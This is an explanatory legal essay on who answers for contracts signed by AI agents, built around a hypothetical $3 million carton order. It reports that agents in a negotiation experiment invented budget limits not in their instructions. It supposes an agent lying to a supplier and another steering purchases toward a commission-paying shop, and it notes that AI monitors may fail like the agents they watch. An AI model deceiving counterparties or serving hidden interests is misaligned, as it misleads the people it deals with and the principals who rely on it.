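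Mistake would be harder to deal with. Suppose one agent offered $5,000 for the logo by mistake, instead of $500, and the other accepted. The Singapore majority's test could help if the fault lay in the smart contract's code, because somebody wrote that code. If the fault arose while the agents were bargaining, the court would again have to look for a programmer who had foreseen the offer.

The smart contract might also pay the $5,000 before anyone noticed. Quoine could return the currency by changing its own records, but a payment on a blockchain might be as final as Lobstar Wilde's transfer. A clearance period before payment would give people at both companies time to read what their agents had agreed.

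## Is control a legal fiction? The argument and the legal proposals

If a contract between two programs can bind their owners, there has to be a reason to hold a company to a deal that nobody there saw. The usual reason is partly that the company controls its program, but critics answer that nobody really controls a system that acts too quickly for people to check.

Suppose the wholesaler's AI agent misreads a forecast of 1 million cartons as 1 million packs of ten. It signs a contract for 10 million cartons at $1 each, ten times what the wholesaler needs in a year, with no right to cancel. The supplier is new and sees nothing odd in the order. By the time the purchasing manager finds the contract in a weekly report, the supplier has spent $3 million on paper and machinery that it can't resell. The wholesaler has only $1.2 million in assets. It bought the AI agent from a small software vendor,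 which had built the product on a large company's AI model. The vendor's engineers had seen this mistake in tests and told nobody. For simplicity, assume that the contract binds the wholesaler and that the supplier's whole loss is $3 million.

### The argument

1. The law attributes the AI agent's contract to the wholesaler, its operator.
2. Part of the justification is that the wholesaler can control the AI agent.
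3. At 600 offers an hour, nobody at the wholesaler can check each contract before it binds.
4. The wholesaler therefore lacks the control that was supposed to justify its liability.

A court could still hold the wholesaler liable, but this would be liability without fault, even if the court cited poor supervision. If the purchasing manager took the blame instead, the manager would be a moral crumple zone. If the law excused both, the supplier would bear the $3 million loss.

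The second step has support in US law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a standard definition under which a legal agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) supports the third step, arguing that AI agents operating at superhuman speed and scale will be costly to monitor.

However, the third step concerns only control at the moment of signing. The wholesaler could have set a hard block on any contract above $100,000, which would have stopped this one without anyone reading it. The argument is therefore strong against a policy that the manager reviews all purchases, but weaker against a company that claims only to control its AI agent's limits.

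A legal fiction is not always a fault. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts convict companies of crimes by combining what several employees knew. This fiction misleads nobody, because nobody thinks a company has a mind. But the claim that a manager controls an AI agent can mislead people, because a supplier or regulator may rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

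Employers have long been liable for acts they did not direct. If a delivery driver negligently injures someone on the job, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, openly holds employers liable without fault, so it doesn't need the fiction that the employer could have intervened to prevent the injury.

Gervais and Nay apply the same reasoning to AI agents. A company that delegates discretion to an AI agent takes the risk of how the agent will use it, and often understands the system better than the other side does. They therefore treat greater autonomy as a reason to hold the company responsible rather than excuse it.

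Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could disown their legal agents' bad contracts, they would keep only the profitable ones, and nobody could safely deal with a legal agent. In the carton example, if the market price rose to $1.20, the contract would be worth $2 million to the wholesaler, which would insist on delivery and resell the cartons. If the price fell to 80 cents, the wholesaler would say that the AI agent had made a mistake.

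In contract law, a broad mandate binds the principal to more of the agent's deals, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver as saying that a principal is less likely to be liable for a more autonomous legal agent's wrongs. Oliver's claim concerns the law on injuries and other civil wrongs. There, an employer is usually liable for the wrongs of employees, whose work it has the right to direct, but not for those of independent contractors, who decide how to do the job. An employer has that right even over a driver 300 miles away. The wholesaler could likewise have given its AI agent different instructions at any time, so the AI agent more closely resembles an employee.

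The comparison with employees has limits. An employee may be careful for fear of being fired, but Kolt notes that pay and penalties don't motivate AI agents, which often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. However, a company can build a spending limit into an AI agent's payment system, which it can't do with an employee. That seems a good reason to expect more of the wholesaler.

The reply therefore justifies holding the wholesaler liable to the supplier, whether or not anyone could have stopped the contract that night, but it does not ensure that the supplier gets its money.

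### What the reply leaves unsolved

One problem is that a company is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable. Kolt questions whether that limit suits AI agents, which behave so unpredictably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens, and published incidents have put operators on notice that AI agents exceed their instructions. An order for the wrong quantity is clearly a foreseeable kind of mistake. Foreseeability matters little to the supplier's claim under the contract, but it would matter if the supplier sued the vendor for negligence.

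A second problem is that the operator may be too poor to pay. The supplier can recover at most $1.2 million from the wholesaler, leaving it $1.8 million short. Limited assets also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose such a contract has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and a control costing $20,000 a year would prevent it. The control is worth buying because it avoids an average loss of $30,000 a year. But the wholesaler can't lose more than it owns, so its own average loss is $12,000 a year, and it saves money by going without the control.

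A third problem is that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their AI programs, a warning by Oliver that Kolt cites. Suppose one wholesaler reviews large contracts and logs every instruction, while another tells its AI agent to "get cartons" and never checks what it does. A court that asked only who had exercised control would find more evidence against the careful company.

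### California's AB 316

California has ruled out the simplest version of this excuse. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes one defence but creates no new kind of liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove a claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. If the supplier sued the vendor, the vendor could not blame the AI agent's autonomy, but it could argue that the wholesaler should have set a limit on quantity. The law does not address the wholesaler's lack of money.

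Courts may reach the same result without such a law. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

### Intent without a mind

Some legal claims require proof of intent, which is hard to provide if no person intended what the AI agent did. Gervais and Nay argue that the law has always inferred intent from behaviour and used it to allocate responsibility. In the American case Lucy v. Zehmer, for example, a court held a man to a written agreement to sell his farm although he said he had been joking.

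They separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from the question of who answers for its behaviour. For the second, a court would consider five factors:

- how much the system did on its own initiative
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design led others to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky or sensitive the setting was.

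The wholesaler's AI agent chose the supplier and the quantity by itself, and the supplier relied on it. Most of the factors therefore favour treating the order as intentional and attributing it to the wholesaler. But this changes little, because contract law already judges the parties by their outward behaviour.

The approach would matter more if the AI agent had lied, for example by telling the supplier that the wholesaler had just won a large customer. Fraud normally requires somebody to know that a statement is false, and nobody at the wholesaler knew that the AI agent had made the statement. Under this approach, a court could treat the lie as intentional and hold the wholesaler responsible, as it would for a human representative's lie.

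Such lies are quite likely. Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, and the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, usually in under half the permitted rounds. Gervais and Nay treat this as evidence that the agents behaved strategically. It might also worry a purchasing manager, because a buyer that never walks away will sometimes accept a bad deal. The evidence is preliminary, since an AI coding agent built the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human guidance.

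One objection is that treating an AI system's behaviour as intentional amounts to treating the system as a person. Gervais and Nay answer that attribution gives the AI agent no rights and leaves responsibility with people and companies. Courts can also attribute intent for one purpose and not another. For instance, they would not find a machine guilty of a crime but might ask whether somebody recklessly deployed it. This flexibility makes it hard for a business to predict how a court will weigh five factors.

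Gervais and Nay accept that victims often won't be able to prove fault, and suggest compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds. This would help the supplier most. Cover for the full $3 million would cost the wholesaler about $30,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer charged almost nothing to a company with the $20,000 control, the wholesaler would have a reason to buy the control.

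### Dividing the $3 million

The wholesaler could share liability with others. Kolt suggests dividing it among those who design, supply and use an AI agent, according to their ability to prevent the harm and their resources to remedy it. The table applies this to the carton contract, with invented figures for the vendor.

| | Knew of the mistake? | Could have prevented it? | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
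| Wholesaler | No | Yes, by limiting the quantity | $1.2 million |
| Software vendor | Yes, from its tests | Yes, by fixing the fault or warning customers | $5 million |
| AI model's developer | Only that such mistakes happen | Partly, by improving the model | Billions |

A court might assign 50% to the vendor ($1.5 million), 40% to the wholesaler ($1.2 million) and 10% to the developer ($300,000), which would cover the supplier's loss. The wholesaler would also have no reason to ignore the risk, because its liability would depend on whether it could have prevented the harm, not on whether it tried.

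Kolt does not say how much weight each criterion should have, and here they conflict. The developer has the most money but could have done the least about this mistake. If wealth counts heavily, the developer will pay for many customers' carelessness, and those customers will have less reason to set limits.

The proposal would probably also require new law in a case like this. In many countries, a business can rarely recover a purely financial loss from a company it has no contract with. The wholesaler does have a contract with the vendor and could try to pass on some of the cost, but Desai and Riedl note that software terms commonly disclaim any guarantee that the software will work perfectly.

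Existing agency law offers a partial template. Kolt cites a rule that makes principals liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" their agents. A similar rule for AI agents would cover the choice of model, as well as a vendor that released a purchasing agent with a known fault. In Anthropic's market experiments, the choice of model affected prices more than instructions about tone did.

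The standard of care is harder to settle. Agency law holds specialists to a higher standard, so a court might expect more of a dedicated purchasing agent than of a general assistant doing the same job. That seems fair, but Kolt warns that it might deter rich developers from building specialised AI agents. Smaller companies might build less reliable ones instead, and would be less able to pay damages.

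### Agency law as a design guide

Desai and Riedl would rather prevent the contract. They argue that agency law cannot apply directly to software, because a program can't consent to act for someone and doesn't fear penalties. Instead, they use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to keep an AI agent within its authority.

Part of their answer is to use the interfaces through which programs exchange information. An AI agent can place an order only if the seller's system accepts it, so the seller can require proof of identity and payment first. In the carton example, the supplier could have asked for a 20% deposit, which would have been $2 million. The wholesaler couldn't have paid that, and the supplier would have found out before buying any paper.

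Desai and Riedl also propose that an AI agent explain itself before it does anything irreversible. The purchasing manager might receive a message saying that the agent was about to order 10 million cartons because it understood the forecast to mean packs of ten. The manager would almost certainly spot the mistake. The wholesaler would have to reserve such messages for large or unusual contracts. They concede that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A false explanation could reassure the manager, although in this case the quantity alone would be enough of a warning.

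They also add a duty of loyalty, which legal agents owe their principals. In one of their examples, a user asks for a phonograph for under $450. The AI agent pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the company that supplies the AI agent earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The wholesaler's contract might have been ruinous for the same reason if the AI agent's vendor earned a commission on every carton.

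Desai and Riedl oppose legal personality for AI agents because companies could use it to limit their liability. They want the companies behind AI agents to remain responsible, but most of their proposals concern design, and they say little about how to divide the $3 million if prevention fails.

### A register of AI agents

Another proposal, from Blycha and colleagues, would require every AI agent to be linked in a register to at least one identified person or company. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Software would check the agent's legal authority each time it acted, and that authority could be revoked with immediate effect.

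If the wholesaler had registered a limit of $500,000 per contract, the supplier's system could have refused the $10 million order immediately. Such a limit resembles the payment mandates described earlier, but would cover contracts as well as payments.

A register that contained only names would achieve much less. The supplier already knew who the buyer was, and registration would not give the wholesaler more money. Lawmakers could copy the rules for cars, which in many countries require insurance as well as registration. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could discourage companies from using AI agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

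Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers who should own an AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, perhaps because another AI system created it or somebody deliberately hid the connection. If one company has exclusive use of the server where the system runs, Fagan would make that company the owner. If the system runs on a cloud provider's servers, the first party to gain access and take custody would own it, and the government could pay a bounty if the system was not otherwise worth taking. But hardly anyone would claim a system if they also had to take on its $3 million debt. Such a rule might bring an untraceable AI agent under control without compensating the supplier.

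Desai and Riedl point out that bad actors would ignore a requirement to label AI agents. The same applies to a requirement to register them. The best response is probably for honest companies to refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues recommend, though a supplier short of orders might still accept one.

### An AI agent with its own assets

The most radical proposal would make the AI agent itself a party to the contract. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. They aim to prevent violent conflict between people and future AI systems that match human abilities but pursue goals people don't want.

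They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Contracts could change the incentives, because years of profitable trade would be worth more to each side than a successful attack. In the same model, merely threatening AI systems with legal penalties does not help. People would already want to switch off a system with goals that conflict with their own, so a penalty gives it no further reason to behave.

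This argument is about keeping the peace, not solving the supplier's problem. Suppose the wholesaler's AI agent were a legal person with $100,000 in its account, and it signed the carton contract in its own name. The supplier could recover only $100,000 and would lose $2.9 million, compared with a loss of $1.8 million if the wholesaler were liable. The wholesaler would keep nearly all its assets. The law could require such an AI agent to hold $3 million, but the wholesaler doesn't have $3 million to give it. Insurance would protect the supplier equally well for much less money up front.

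A careful supplier could ask the wholesaler to guarantee the AI agent's debts, as lenders sometimes ask of a new subsidiary's parent company. The wholesaler would then be liable again, so the AI agent's legal personality would make little difference.

Companies may already be able to get a similar effect through a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners normally don't have to pay its debts. Gervais and Nay say that AI systems can lawfully operate LLCs in several US states without continuous human oversight. Fagan, however, thinks the law probably prohibits companies without human managers, but that an LLC is the most likely way around this rule.

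Gervais and Nay argue that legal personality would make an AI system answerable even though nobody can meaningfully fine or punish it. It could also let the people who retain control shift the blame. Other scholars answer that legal personality is only a bundle of rules, so its effects depend on which rules it contains. Rules that left the wholesaler liable for the AI agent's debts would remove most of these objections, but also most of the reason for creating a new legal person.

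### Will human oversight of companies fade?

The proposals for limits and explanations assume that people will remain worth consulting, but Fagan expects human oversight of companies to erode as machines outperform the overseers. US company law lets directors rely in good faith on subordinates they have reason to trust, and Fagan would extend this to software. If a tax program were more accurate than human specialists, directors might only have to confirm that it was still better and up to date, without checking its work.

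For that to happen, machines would have to be better at monitoring as well as at the work itself. Some evidence for this comes from coding, where Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But Kolt warns that AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the AI agents they watch, and that a failure could do more damage once people rely on them.

Companies would also need a way to know that the machine was better. Unlike a calculator, which does the same sums every day, a purchasing agent will meet suppliers and market conditions that no test covered. Fagan acknowledges that companies still need managers' discretion because they can't foresee every change. The view therefore applies first to narrow tasks whose rules somebody can write down.

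Even a machine that is better on average might need a human check. Suppose the wholesaler places 1.2 million orders a year. Human buyers would get 1% of them wrong, at an average cost of $20 each, for a yearly loss of $240,000. The AI agent would get only 0.1% wrong and lose $24,000, but its 1% yearly chance of signing the $3 million contract adds an average of $30,000. Its total average loss would still be much lower, at $54,000 a year. But the contract would bankrupt the wholesaler, and a person who read only the orders above $100,000 could stop it. Human oversight would become redundant only if a machine could catch such rare contracts at least as reliably as a person could.

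The law would have to change too. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, directors must be human, and Fagan cites a legal scholar who argues that boards must keep some power to overrule AI. If lawmakers removed such requirements, it would be harder to justify holding a company liable on the basis of human control. Delegation would still justify it, because the owners would have chosen to run the company that way and would still take the profits.
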